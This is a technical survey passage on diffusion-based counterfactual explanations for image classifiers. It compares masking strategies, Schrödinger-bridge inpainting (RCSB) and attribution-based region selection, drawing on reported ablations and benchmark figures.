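Here $\delta$ turns the pixel differences into a mask much as ACE does, with a smaller 5-pixel square on CelebA, and $\tilde{x}_t$ is the factual image with the noise of step $t$ added. The third line matters most for the objection because the classifier's gradient comes from an image that already has the original pixels outside the mask. If restoring those pixels weakens the evidence for the target class, the remaining steps can strengthen it inside the mask.

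FastDiME delays masking because early estimates of the clean image are blurred, so they differ from a sharp photograph wherever there is fine detail. It starts denoising at step 60 of 200, counting down, and applies no mask until step 30. On 4,000 CelebA images with smile as the target, this gave an FID of 8.19 (lower is better), compared with 10.27 without any mask and 11.49 with masking from the first step. The flip rate was about 99% in all three cases.

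The width of the mask also affects how much the image changes. In their work on shortcuts, Weng and colleagues varied the width when removing pacemakers from chest X-rays. The average pixel change was 0.0484 with a 5-pixel square and 0.1054 with a 55-pixel square, close to the unmasked method's 0.1082.

Two slower variants of FastDiME make the edit twice. FastDiME-2 completes an unmasked edit, derives a mask from it, and generates the edit again with that mask fixed. FastDiME-2+ does the same but uses moving masks in the first pass. Like ACE, both take the mask from a finished edit, but the classifier also guides their second pass. On CelebA smiles, the average number of changed attributes was 3.12 for FastDiME, 3.06 for FastDiME-2 and 2.91 for FastDiME-2+, compared with 3.72 for DiME. All three FastDiME versions flipped the classifier's prediction on about 99% of the images. The second pass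 roughly doubled the running time for five images, from 13.6 seconds to 23.1 for FastDiME-2 and 27.0 for FastDiME-2+.

*MaskDiME* criticises masks based on pixel differences because a large difference need not mean that the classifier relies on that pixel. In its example, such a mask left changes scattered over the face, almost as if there were no mask. The lower attribute counts suggest that FastDiME's masks do restrain the edit on average, though perhaps only loosely.

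### Does inpainting undo the flip?

ACE's figures give little support to Weng and colleagues' objection. The flip rate for smiles was 99.82% before the merge and 99.86% after it, and for age it fell only from 99.55% to 99.35%. The merge probably has little effect because it repeats the noising and denoising that the attack was optimised to survive, and only the restored pixels outside the mask are new.

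Weng and colleagues also applied ACE's inpainting stage, with its default settings for CelebA, to their own counterfactuals from FastDiME without masks. The flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64.0% for smiles and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. FastDiME-2 starts from the same kind of unmasked edit and uses a fixed mask of the same 15-pixel width, yet it flipped 99.8% for both attributes, so restricting the edit to a region did not cause the drop. FastDiME-2 adds more noise than ACE's inpainting and so redraws the region more thoroughly, but it can do this without losing the flip because the classifier still guides it.

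Unguided inpainting can thus undo a flip. ACE largely avoids this problem because its attack already accounts for the filter. If the same clean-up step is added to another counterfactual method, the flips may not survive, so they have to be checked again on the merged images.

### Conflicting flip rates for ACE

*MaskDiME* lists much lower flip rates for the L2 version of ACE on CelebA, 84.3% for smiles and 77.5% for age. It takes the figures in its comparison from earlier papers, and these two exactly match the rates in Weng and colleagues' comparison. Weng and colleagues copied most of ACE's scores from the original paper but computed the flip rates themselves. The lower rates in the two papers therefore come from a single measurement.

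Weng and colleagues' results still conflict with the original ones. Jeanneret and colleagues report success rates of 95% or more for their methods, and their ablation gives 99.35% for the L2 version on age, where Weng and colleagues found 77.5%. The two groups are much closer for the L1 version on smiles, at 99.86% and 97.6%. Weng and colleagues used the same trained classifier and diffusion model, so a different classifier cannot explain the gap.

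One possible cause is that ACE's edits barely cross the decision boundary, as Weng and colleagues observe. On average, the L2 version changed the classifier's confidence by 0.59 for smiles and 0.48 for age, compared with 0.82 and 0.69 for FastDiME. With such a small margin, different random noise or the rounding of pixel values in a saved file might reverse a flip. However, the averages are weak evidence for this because they include failed edits, which would make them low anyway.

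## The region-constrained Schrödinger bridge

ACE and FastDiME both use diffusion models trained to generate whole images from noise, and both need extra steps to keep the fixed pixels unchanged. Sobieski and colleagues instead started with a network already trained to fill gaps in photographs, and used the classifier to guide the filling from the first step almost to the last. They named the method Region-constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge (RCSB).

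### A path that starts from the masked image

The network is an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge. In *I²SB*, Liu, Vahdat and colleagues (2023) start the bridge from the damaged image because it already shows most of the result, whereas diffusion models for repairing images usually start from pure noise.

The name goes back to a problem that Erwin Schrödinger posed in the early 1930s. Take a purely random process $\mathbb{P}$, such as the spread of noise, and two distributions $p_A$ and $p_B$. Among all random processes that begin in $p_A$ and end in $p_B$, the bridge is the one closest to $\mathbb{P}$:

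$$\min_{\mathbb{Q}\,\in\,\Pi(p_A,\,p_B)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}).$$

$\Pi(p_A,p_B)$ is the set of processes whose endpoint distributions are $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions over whole paths differ. For inpainting, $p_A$ is the distribution of complete photographs and $p_B$ is the distribution of masked ones. If $p_B$ is Gaussian noise, the bridge reduces to an ordinary diffusion model.

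Solving the Schrödinger bridge problem in general takes a lot of computation, because the solution consists of two functions, one for each end of the path, that depend on each other. On images 256 pixels wide, an earlier bridge method was six times slower than an ordinary diffusion model and used three times the memory. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each photograph its own bridge. *Measurement Embedded Schrödinger Bridge for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains that they represent the clean images as a sum of separate points instead of a continuous distribution. The two functions then no longer depend on each other, and the bridge trains as efficiently as a diffusion model. However, training needs pairs of damaged and intact images, which for inpainting are easy to make by masking complete photographs.

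For a single pair, the path has a closed form. Let time $t$ run from 0, at the complete photograph $x_0$, to 1, at the masked one $x_1$, and let noise enter at the rate $\beta_t$. Write $\sigma_t^2 = \int_0^t \beta_s\,ds$ for the noise accumulated since the start and $\bar\sigma_t^2 = \int_t^1 \beta_s\,ds$ for the noise still to come. Spreading forwards from $x_0$ gives a normal distribution around $x_0$ with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Spreading backwards from $x_1$ gives one around $x_1$ with variance $\bar\sigma_t^2$. Multiplying the two densities gives the posterior between the endpoints. With $w_t = \sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\bar\sigma_t^2)$ for the share of the total noise that has accumulated by time $t$, it is

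$$q(x_t \mid x_0, x_1) = \mathcal{N}\big((1-w_t)\,x_0 + w_t\,x_1,\;\; w_t\,\bar\sigma_t^2\,I\big).$$

Training uses this formula directly. At each iteration, one takes a photograph, masks it, picks a random time $t$, draws $x_t$ from the posterior, and adjusts the network $\epsilon_\psi(x_t,t)$ so that its output comes closer to $(x_t-x_0)/\sigma_t$. Solving for $x_0$ turns that output into a clean-image estimate:

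$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\psi(x_t, t).$$

This estimate is simpler than the one for an ordinary diffusion model because the bridge never scales the signal down, so no division is needed to undo the scaling.

To fill a gap, the sampler starts at the masked image and works back to $t=0$. At each step it computes $\hat{x}_0$, treats it as the true endpoint, and moves slightly closer to it. The next estimate is usually better because less of the path remains.

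### The deterministic limit

RCSB uses a version of the bridge that adds no noise along the way. If the noise rate $\beta_t$ shrinks towards zero, the variance in the posterior disappears. The weights of $x_0$ and $x_1$ remain, because they are ratios in which the size of $\beta_t$ cancels. With a constant rate, the path becomes a straight line between the two images:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

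A deterministic path works poorly when the masked area is blank, because the image has many plausible completions but the path leads to only one. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that removing the randomness with blank masks worsened the FID by 50.9 for a square hole in the centre and by 13.0 for irregular masks covering 20 to 30% of the image. When they filled the masked area with Gaussian noise before the first step, the deterministic version did as well as the random one, since each noise pattern leads to its own completion.

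The starting noise is therefore the only source of variety in RCSB. Sobieski and colleagues ran the method twice with different noise on 256 images of zebras and sorrels and measured the perceptual distance between the two results. The distance averaged 0.067 when the region covered 10% of the image and 0.129 when it covered 30%.

### Why this path suits a classifier

Outside the editable region the two endpoints are the same, so the straight path between them keeps the original pixel values: $(1-t)\,x^* + t\,x^* = x^*$. If the region covers 30% of the photograph, the other 70% of every intermediate image in RCSB is identical to the original. RePaint instead surrounds the region with a copy of the original that stays noisy until the end.

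Sobieski and colleagues say they chose the bridge mainly because the sharp surroundings bring the classifier's input closer to the clean images it was trained on. The gradient for "sorrel" can also depend on the meadow around the animal.

Most of the bridge's advantage lies outside the region. Inside it, the bridge mixes content with noise much as an ordinary diffusion model does, and the noise dominates at the start. In RCSB, both the classifier and the diffusion network receive clean surroundings, whereas in FastDiME the classifier receives clean surroundings but the diffusion network receives noisy ones.

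The bridge also needs few steps. Liu and colleagues compared it with Palette, a diffusion model that starts from noise and takes the damaged image as an extra input. They started both models from the same weights. On irregular masks covering 20 to 30% of the image, the bridge came close to its best quality with 2 to 10 network evaluations, while Palette needed at least 100.

### The algorithm

RCSB takes a factual image $x^*$, a mask $R$, a target class $y$, a starting time $\tau$, a guidance scale $s$ and a number of steps $N$, which is 100 by default. It then proceeds as follows, with $x_n$ for the image at time $t_n$:

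1. Fill the region with Gaussian noise $z$, which gives $x^{\text{noise}} = (\mathbf{1}-R)\odot x^* + R\odot z$.
2. Divide the time from 0 to $\tau$ into $N$ steps, $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=\tau$, and start from the mixture $x_N = (1-\tau)\,x^* + \tau\,x^{\text{noise}}$.
3. Compute the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ from $x_n$.
4. Compute the classifier's gradient on that estimate, $g_n = \nabla_{x_n}\log f(y \mid \hat{x}_0)$.
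5. Smooth the gradient with ADAM, a standard optimiser, to obtain $\bar g_n$.
6. At the first step only, store the length of the smoothed gradient, $\gamma = \lVert \bar g_N \rVert_2$.
7. Push the image towards the target class: $\bar x_n = x_n + s\,\bar g_n/\gamma$.
8. Move towards the estimate: $x_{n-1} = \mu_{n-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \bar\mu_{n-1}\,\bar x_n$.

Steps 3 to 8 repeat until $n$ reaches 1, and $x_0$ is the counterfactual. The weights in the last line come from the posterior. With $\sigma_n^2$ for the noise variance accumulated up to time $t_n$, they simplify to

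$$\bar\mu_{n-1} = \frac{\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu_{n-1} = 1-\bar\mu_{n-1}.$$

At the final step $\sigma_0^2$ is zero, so $\bar\mu_0=0$ and the algorithm returns $\hat{x}_0$ itself. This enforces the region constraint, because in the inpainting set-up of Liu and colleagues the network predicts only the masked area and the estimate has the original pixels everywhere else. It also means that the last guidance from the classifier has no effect on the result.

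RCSB uses the mask and the starting time to limit how far the edit moves from the factual image. These steps include no distance penalty, so the classifier provides the only gradient. DiME and FastDiME need perceptual and pixel penalties to limit the edit, and their gradients mix the classifier's signal with those of the penalties.

### What each addition repairs

The simplest way to guide the bridge is to apply the classifier directly to $x_n$ and add the raw gradient. Sobieski and colleagues started with this method and added one improvement at a time. They tested each version on about 2,000 ImageNet photographs of zebras and sorrels that a ResNet50 classifier had labelled correctly. For each image, an automatic procedure used an attribution map to choose a region covering 30% of the area. They also used each version to edit one zebra photograph in which the region contained the whole animal.

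| Version | FID | The zebra photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier applied to $x_n$ | 46.4 | Unrealistic filling with little sign of a sorrel |
| + clean-image estimate | 27.5 | A shape like a sorrel, with parts missing |
| + ADAM | 23.1 | The missing parts appear |
| + division by the first gradient's length | 20.2 | Fewer artefacts and better colour balance |
| + truncated start | 16.1 | A subtler change that keeps more of the original |

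The clean-image estimate accounts for the largest improvement. Without it, the classifier receives a sharp meadow with an animal-shaped patch of noise in the middle, and its gradient inside the patch means little. The estimate replaces that noise with the network's current prediction of the finished content. Weng and colleagues used the same remedy to speed up DiME, and newer methods have kept it. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, for example, also applies classifier guidance through the denoised prediction, but edits separate representations of the objects in a scene.

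Even on clean estimates, the length of the gradient jumped about from step to step. Sobieski and colleagues suspected that this caused the artefacts and the missing parts of the animal. ADAM keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and divides one by the square root of the other:

$$\bar g_n = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_n}{\sqrt{\hat v_n}+\varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, $\alpha$ is a fixed step size, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average in the numerator damps sudden changes of direction. The denominator evens out the step sizes across pixels, so that a pixel with a steep gradient doesn't move much further than its neighbours.

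ADAM changed the scale of the gradients so much that the usual guidance scale of 1 produced extreme artefacts, and Sobieski and colleagues had to lower it to about 0.01. This led them to divide by $\gamma$, so that the first push has length $s$ and later ones may be longer or shorter. They had also tried varying the guidance scale over time on fixed schedules, including exponential and Gaussian ones, but dividing by $\gamma$ worked better than all of them.

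They call this step adaptive normalisation, but in their pseudocode the length $\gamma$ depends almost entirely on how many pixel values have a noticeable gradient, and hardly on how strongly the classifier reacts to the image. This is because at ADAM's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ its square, so the quotient is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for each of those values. The improvement from 23.1 to 20.2 may therefore come from a better step size in general. The first push also resembles a step of the attack in ACE, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that favours the target class, but the bridge then redraws the region many more times.

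Part of the reduction in FID from the truncated start is trivial, because FID compares the edited images with the originals, and an edit that starts from a mixture with the original keeps more of it. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge this. The additions are also cumulative, so each figure shows the improvement over the previous additions, and a different order might have changed how much improvement each one showed.

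### Strong guidance early, weak guidance late

RCSB also departs from theory in how much weight it gives the classifier's gradient at each step. Under Bayes' rule, the gradient would be multiplied by $\sigma_n^2$ and added to the clean-image estimate, so its weight in the next image would be $\mu_{n-1}\sigma_n^2$. RCSB instead adds the gradient to $x_n$ without the factor $\sigma_n^2$, which gives it a weight of $\bar\mu_{n-1}$.

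Sobieski and colleagues made the change because it gave more meaningful edits. They explain that $\mu_{n-1}$ is largest at the end of the process, when only fine detail can still change. A strong push then is most likely to produce an adversarial pattern. Since $\bar\mu_{n-1}$ equals $1-\mu_{n-1}$, it is largest at the beginning and smallest at the end.

The explanation is only half right, because it leaves out the factor $\sigma_n^2$, which shrinks as $\mu_{n-1}$ grows. Multiplied out, the theoretical weight is

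$$\mu_{n-1}\,\sigma_n^2 = \sigma_n^2 - \sigma_{n-1}^2,$$

which is the noise variance belonging to that one step. Liu and colleagues use a noise rate that falls off at both ends of the path, so with evenly spaced steps the theoretical weight is small at the end too.

The new weight fades as intended, but late. With a constant noise rate and 100 equal steps, $\bar\mu_{n-1}$ is 0.99 at the first step, 0.90 with ten steps to go, 0.50 at the second-last step and 0 at the last. The classifier therefore acts at almost full strength for most of the run and loses its influence only in the last few steps. Because the weight no longer follows from Bayes' rule, the result only approximates a sample from the distribution that defines a region-constrained counterfactual.

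### Choosing the starting time

The starting time $\tau$ controls how much of the region's original content survives. At $\tau=1$ the region begins as pure noise, and at $\tau=0.6$ as 40% original and 60% noise. Like diffusion models, the bridge settles the overall structure of an image early and the details late. A late start (small $\tau$) therefore keeps the zebra's outline and lets the classifier change its coat, while an early start allows a new outline.

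Sobieski and colleagues preferred values of $\tau$ between 0.3 and 0.6 for the most appealing images. When a segmentation model supplied an object's exact outline, they used 0.4 to preserve more of the original. To change shapes, they raised both $\tau$ and the region's size. These settings turned a pretzel into a bagel and a hatchet head into a hammer head. When a vulture became a flamingo, its legs grew longer and thinner, and its head faced the other way.

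Flip rates were slightly higher with a later start (smaller $\tau$), even though the classifier then has less freedom to change the region. For zebras and sorrels, with regions covering 15% of the image and a guidance scale of 2, lowering $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the flip rate from 94.8% to 97.7%. It also raised S³, which measures similarity to the original image, from 0.86 to 0.89. With smaller regions and stronger guidance, lowering $\tau$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the flip rate from 94.3% to 95.8%.

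A likely reason is that the algorithm divides the shorter path into the same number of steps. Classifier guidance changes the image just as often, but the bridge redraws it less between these changes. If so, a low $\tau$ makes the procedure more like an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, and a high flip rate at such a setting does not prove that the edit is meaningful.

### The same guidance with other samplers

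RCSB combines a new guidance method with a new generator, and either might explain its results. To separate their effects, Sobieski and colleagues applied the guidance to RePaint, MCG (manifold constrained gradient) and DDRM (denoising diffusion restoration models), three inpainting methods that use an ordinary diffusion model. At each noise level, MCG takes an extra gradient step to make the clean-image estimate agree with the known pixels, then copies those pixels in. DDRM combines the known pixels with the model's prediction of the clean image.

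They added the smoothed and rescaled gradient to the mean of each denoising step for RePaint and MCG, and to the predicted clean image for DDRM. They tuned the guidance for each method by hand on a few images and chose the regions automatically, as for RCSB. The results for zebras and sorrels are below. The ranges for RCSB cover three settings, with regions of 10 to 30% of the image.

| Sampler | Network evaluations per image | Images edited (approx.) | FID | S³ | Flip rate (%) |
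|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePaint | 2,410 | 400 | 63.8 | 0.55 | 99.3 |
| MCG | 1,000 | 800 | 43.2 | 0.73 | 96.0 |
| DDRM | 200 | 2,000 | 42.5 | 0.69 | 99.6 |
| RCSB | 100 | 2,000 | 8.0–13.0 | 0.82–0.88 | 94.7–99.7 |

All four samplers flipped the classifier's prediction for nearly every image, so the guidance works without the bridge. The bridge improves realism, closeness to the original and speed. The evaluations in the table are forward passes through the generator, and each comes with a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. RePaint therefore needed 24 times as much computation per image as RCSB.

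The FID scores exaggerate the method's advantage over RePaint and MCG. Sobieski and colleagues limited each rival method to 24 hours on an A100 GPU per task, and in that time RePaint finished only about 400 images and MCG about 800. FID compares the means and covariances of about two thousand image features. A few hundred images give only a rough estimate of these, and the estimation error raises the score. Sobieski and colleagues mention this sensitivity to sample size elsewhere, when they explain the higher FID of their own test with object outlines.

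DDRM offers the fairest comparison because it edited about as many images as RCSB. Its FID of 42.5 is more than three times RCSB's highest. The difference was smaller on the other two tasks. DDRM scored 60.5 on cheetahs and cougars, where RCSB scored 17.2 to 30.2, and 59.2 on the two cat breeds, where RCSB scored 23.0 to 41.1.

Part of the remaining gap could come from the truncated start. The published description of the three adaptations covers only the gradient, so the adapted methods may have begun from pure noise and lost all the original content of the region. But truncation cannot explain the whole gap, because in the stepwise test on zebras and sorrels, RCSB without truncation reached an FID of 20.2 with regions covering 30% of the image, less than half of DDRM's score.

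Training for inpainting is a more serious alternative explanation. The bridge was trained to fill in masked photographs, while the diffusion model behind the three rivals was trained only to generate whole images. Liu and colleagues compared inpainting methods without any classifier, on irregular masks covering 20 to 30% of the image. DDRM had an FID of 8.6 and the bridge 3.2, so DDRM was the weaker inpainter even without guidance. Palette, which starts from noise but was trained on masked images, scored 4.1, close to the bridge. Sobieski and colleagues did not test a guided version of Palette, which would show how much of RCSB's advantage comes from starting from the masked image rather than from noise, and how much from training on inpainting.

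### A generator trained on the classifier's own data

Several other counterfactual methods use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on about five billion images. Sobieski and colleagues instead use a bridge trained on the same data as the classifier, which for a typical ImageNet classifier is about one million images. They avoided Stable Diffusion because it might flip a decision by adding a realistic feature that was absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier's response to such a feature is more or less accidental, and a viewer could mistake the feature for something the classifier had learned about the target class.

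This is a sound choice for finding out what a classifier learned from its data. It is less suitable for predicting how the classifier will behave after deployment, when images may well contain unfamiliar features. It also doesn't exclude all strange images, because a region constraint can produce new combinations of familiar parts, such as a cat with a tiger's paws.

Every dataset needs its own bridge, which makes the method harder to apply to a new problem. For the face photographs of CelebA, Sobieski and colleagues took the diffusion network that Jeanneret and colleagues had trained for DiME and trained it for another 100,000 iterations. For CelebA-HQ, a smaller set of faces at higher resolution, they trained a different existing network for another 40,000 iterations. For small images of handwritten digits, they trained the bridge from scratch.

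### How large the region can be

Liu and colleagues trained the bridge on masks covering 20 to 30% of the image, which is why the editable region has a practical limit of about 40 to 45%. They also trained a version on masks of 10 to 20%, but Sobieski and colleagues used the 20 to 30% version in all their ImageNet tests because it also worked well on smaller regions.

Because of this limit, their test with exact object outlines excluded every photograph in which the outline covered more than 40% of the image. The results therefore leave out close-ups, in which the animal fills most of the frame and the classifier has little background to rely on.

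The mathematics allows larger regions, and the bridge could be trained on larger masks. But a larger region leaves less context to constrain the filling and less of the sharp surroundings that help both networks. Sobieski and colleagues consider good results on a region of around 90% of the image an open research problem.

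## How the region is chosen

The bridge works with any mask of a suitable size, so someone has to decide where the mask goes. Sobieski and colleagues computed some regions from the classifier, outlined others with a segmentation model, and drew the rest by hand. Computing a region relies on an attribution map being able to find the evidence the classifier uses. Segmentation relies on that evidence lying on an object someone can name, and drawing by hand relies on the user already suspecting the right place. These masks all stay fixed during the edit, whereas several methods from 2026 compute a new mask at every step.

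### Regions from an attribution map

By default, RCSB uses an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from an uninformative baseline image $b$, often plain black, and moves towards the factual image $x^*$ in small steps, adding up the classifier's gradient along the way. The score of pixel $i$ for the predicted class $k$ is

$$A_i = (x^*_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(k \mid b+\alpha(x^*-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

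These scores are too scattered to use directly. In a photograph of a squirrel, the highest scores clustered around the head, but keeping the top 5% of pixels gave a region made of specks. Sobieski and colleagues therefore divided the image into square cells, added up the absolute scores in each cell, and kept the highest-scoring cells until they covered a chosen share of the image. With cells 16 pixels wide and a share of 5%, the region covered only the squirrel's head. Because the sums use absolute values, evidence against the predicted class counts as much as evidence for it.

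The main tests used cells 4 pixels wide and shares of 10, 20 and 30%. For the most appealing images, Sobieski and colleagues suggest cells of 8 to 16 pixels and a share of 10 to 15%. In one photograph labelled "guacamole", the procedure selected a bowl of guacamole in the background, and the bridge filled it with cabbage.

They also compared eleven attribution methods on the zebra and sorrel photographs, always keeping 20% of the image.

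| Attribution method | How it scores a pixel | Flip rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient of the class score | 98.4 | 15.2 |
| DeepLift | Change in the network's activations relative to a baseline | 97.9 | 9.2 |
| Input × Gradient | Gradient times pixel value | 97.8 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient summed along a path from a baseline | 97.4 | 9.5 |
| GradientSHAP | Similar, averaged over random baselines | 97.4 | 10.5 |
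| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient without the negative signals on the way back | 96.5 | 13.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation times Grad-CAM | 96.1 | 15.1 |
| LRP | Class score passed back layer by layer | 93.6 | 7.5 |
| LIME | Simple model of how hiding image segments affects the score | 88.4 | 12.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Late feature maps, weighted by their gradients | 87.1 | 14.1 |
| Occlusion | Drop in the score when a patch covers the pixel | 86.0 | 13.9 |

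Sobieski and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients as the most balanced method, although DeepLift and Input × Gradient did very slightly better on all five scores.

The three methods with the lowest flip rates, Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME, score patches or segments, while most of the others use gradients to score individual pixels. Their flip rates are probably lower because the classifier's gradient also drives the edit. An edit can change the classifier's output most in a region with large gradients, whether or not that region contains the evidence behind the original decision. The flip rate is therefore a better measure of how well a map suits the editing method than of how accurately it describes the classifier.

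### Outlines and drawn regions

To outline objects, Sobieski and colleagues used LangSAM, which finds the object matching a text prompt and traces its edge. With prompts such as "zebra" and "cheetah", edits inside the outlines flipped the classifier's prediction for 98.9 to 99.4% of images, depending on the pair of classes. LangSAM uses no information from the classifier, yet its regions worked almost as well as attribution regions covering 30% of the image. FID was higher with LangSAM's regions, at 32.8 against 13.0 with attribution regions for the zebra and sorrel pair. They attributed this to editing whole, complex objects and to using fewer images.

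Outlining an object works well when the question is about that object alone. In a photograph of lemons among other fruit, the edit could change only the lemons, and the classifier predicted "orange" once they had turned more orange. An outline can also protect parts of the image that generators draw badly. In an edit that changed a night snake into a kingsnake, restricting changes to the snake kept the model from distorting a hand.

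The user draws a region by painting on the image with a brush. Sobieski and colleagues changed a classifier's prediction from arctic fox to red fox by editing only the ears and muzzle, and also by editing only the paws and belly. Either region alone would have made a convincing explanation, so the user partly decides what the explanation will be. Also, no one would have outlined the copyright caption in the jay photograph without already suspecting that it mattered.

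### ECED: an attribution region in latent space

Attribution maps for two similar classes often highlight the same region. The maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat", for instance, may both highlight the face. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECED, a method that uses an attribution map only to decide where to edit and a diffusion model to show what has to change there.

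Luu and colleagues use Score-CAM to compute a map for the original class, then keep the pixels with values above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map from a late layer and weights that feature map by the class score of the masked image.

The edit takes place in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the edited latent back into pixels. ECED repeats the following round many times:

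1. Add a little noise to the latent (5 steps out of 50) and denoise it, resetting everything outside the mask to an equally noisy copy of the background at each step.
2. Decode the result and compute the classifier's loss for the target class.
3. Change the latent in the direction that lowers the loss, but only inside the mask.

Discarding the gradient outside the mask slows the edit but doesn't reverse it. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ is the part inside the mask, the cosine of the angle between them is $\lVert v\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$. As long as $v$ isn't zero, the angle is below 90 degrees, and a small enough step along $v$ still lowers the loss. A smaller mask makes the angle larger. In a test on 100 images, a mask threshold of 0.5 let all edits flip the prediction. At 0.7, where the masks were smaller, 95% did.

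The denoising in step 1 also follows a text prompt that names the target class, such as "a photo of a zebra". Some of the new content therefore comes from what Stable Diffusion associates with the class name, so the edit is weaker evidence about the classifier.

### MaskDiME: two nested masks

*MaskDiME* takes its masks from the gradient of the classification loss for the target class. This gradient already guides the edit, so a new mask costs almost nothing, whereas Integrated Gradients needs dozens of passes through the classifier. At each step, the method averages the gradient's absolute value over the colour channels, ranks the pixels, and builds two masks:

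- The larger mask, $M^z_t$, is the $M_t$ of the earlier formula for moving masks and determines where the noisy image may change.
- The smaller mask, $M^x_t$, covers the highest-ranked half or quarter of those pixels and determines which changes the classifier receives.

As in FastDiME, the next gradient comes from a clean-image estimate with the original pixels restored, here everywhere outside the smaller mask.

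The second mask solves a problem that appeared when both masks were the same. As the edit brought the image closer to the target class, the classifier's gradient weakened until the penalties for differing from the original dominated the guidance. Withholding part of the edit from the classifier keeps its gradient stronger. It also means the finished image can contain more of the edit than the classifier received during guidance.

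In the ablation on CelebA smiles, the FID was 15.94 without a mask, 4.21 with a fixed mask and 0.71 with moving masks. About three quarters of the improvement came from having a mask, and the rest from letting it move. The flip rate was between 99.7 and 100% in all three cases. Making the two masks equal left the FID at 0.71. The smaller inner mask raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87 but also raised the number of changed facial attributes from 2.66 to 2.78.

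### FiRe: one noise level and a growing mask

Most diffusion edits pass through each noise level once. Early, noisy steps can make large changes but are hard to confine, while late steps are precise but can't change much. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by staying at a single intermediate level. It mixes 60% of the factual image with 40% noise and revises this mixture up to 15 times. A network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a clean image from the mixture in one pass.

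Each round starts with an attribution map for the target class. FiRe averages the classifier's gradient over 20 slightly altered copies of the current image, keeps the top 5% of pixels for smiles or 12% for age, discards all but the largest connected patch, and enlarges that patch a little. The result is the current mask $M_k$. FiRe then adds it to a hard mask that contains all the earlier ones:

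$$H_k = H_{k-1}\cup M_k.$$

The classifier's gradient changes the noisy mixture inside $H_k$, and FiRe resets the mixture to its starting values everywhere else. If the hard mask could shrink, the reset would erase half-finished changes whenever the attribution map shifted.

FiRe blends the predicted clean image with the factual one using a separate soft mask, which is $M_k$ with blurred edges. A change can therefore stay in the noisy mixture without appearing in the finished image.

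The method stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Over 99% of successful edits stopped within ten rounds. On CelebA-HQ smiles, stopping early improved the FID from 3.47 to 1.98, and the flip rate stayed at 99.9%. But the method needs a new Pixel Mean Flow network for every dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four GPUs.

### CLEAR: Grad-CAM masks on a latent flow

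*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies moving masks in latent space. Its generator uses flow matching, in which a network predicts the velocity $v_t$ that carries a noisy latent towards a clean one. Time runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the clean latent. Generation starts at time 0.6, with a mixture of 60% factual latent and 40% noise, and takes 20 steps.

The velocity gives the classifier's push a direction to be measured against. Let $u_t$ be the direction that lowers the classification loss. Where it opposes the flow, CLEAR splits it into a part $u_{t\parallel}$ along the velocity and a part $u_{t\perp}$ at right angles, and weakens only the first:

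$$\hat{u}_t = u_{t\perp} + (1-\beta_t)\,u_{t\parallel}, \qquad \beta_t = \min\!\Big(1,\; \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{-\cos(u_t,v_t)}{0.5}\Big)\Big).$$

On CelebA-HQ smiles, this gave an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. Keeping the opposing part in full worsened the FID to 4.47, and removing it completely lowered the flip rate to 95.6%.

CLEAR computes its mask with Grad-CAM for the target class. It keeps the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, then selects the largest connected patch and enlarges it, much as FiRe does. A new mask replaces the old one after every step, so a region included earlier can be dropped. CLEAR averages the mask down to the latent grid and uses the result as soft weights that apply the classifier's guidance inside the region. Outside the region, the latent follows the unguided flow.

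For smiles, reducing the share from 5% to 3% lowered the flip rate to 88.0%, while raising it to 8% left the rate at 99.6% and worsened the FID to 2.63.

### C-VCE: a mask alongside a concept layer

C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, adds a layer of named concepts to the denoising network. The layer predicts concepts such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy latent. The user requests an edit by overwriting one of these predictions, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network uses the new value when removing noise.

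A mask determines where the new concept applies. C-VCE computes the gradient of a classifier's prediction for the target concept on the clean-image estimate, divides it by its largest absolute value, and keeps the places where the result exceeds 0.1. With $z^*$ for the original latent and $\epsilon^{(w)}$ for the noise prediction under the new concept, the noise to remove is

$$\hat\epsilon = M\odot \epsilon^{(w)} + (\mathbf{1}-M)\odot\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^*}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

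The fraction is the noise that would have turned $z^*$ into $z_t$, so removing it leads back to the original. Without a mask, this pull toward the original would grow as the noise decreased and could undo the edit.

The published threshold applies to the signed gradient, so it excludes places where lowering a latent value would raise the prediction, even if the effect is large. This exclusion seems arbitrary because the sign of a latent value has no fixed visual meaning.

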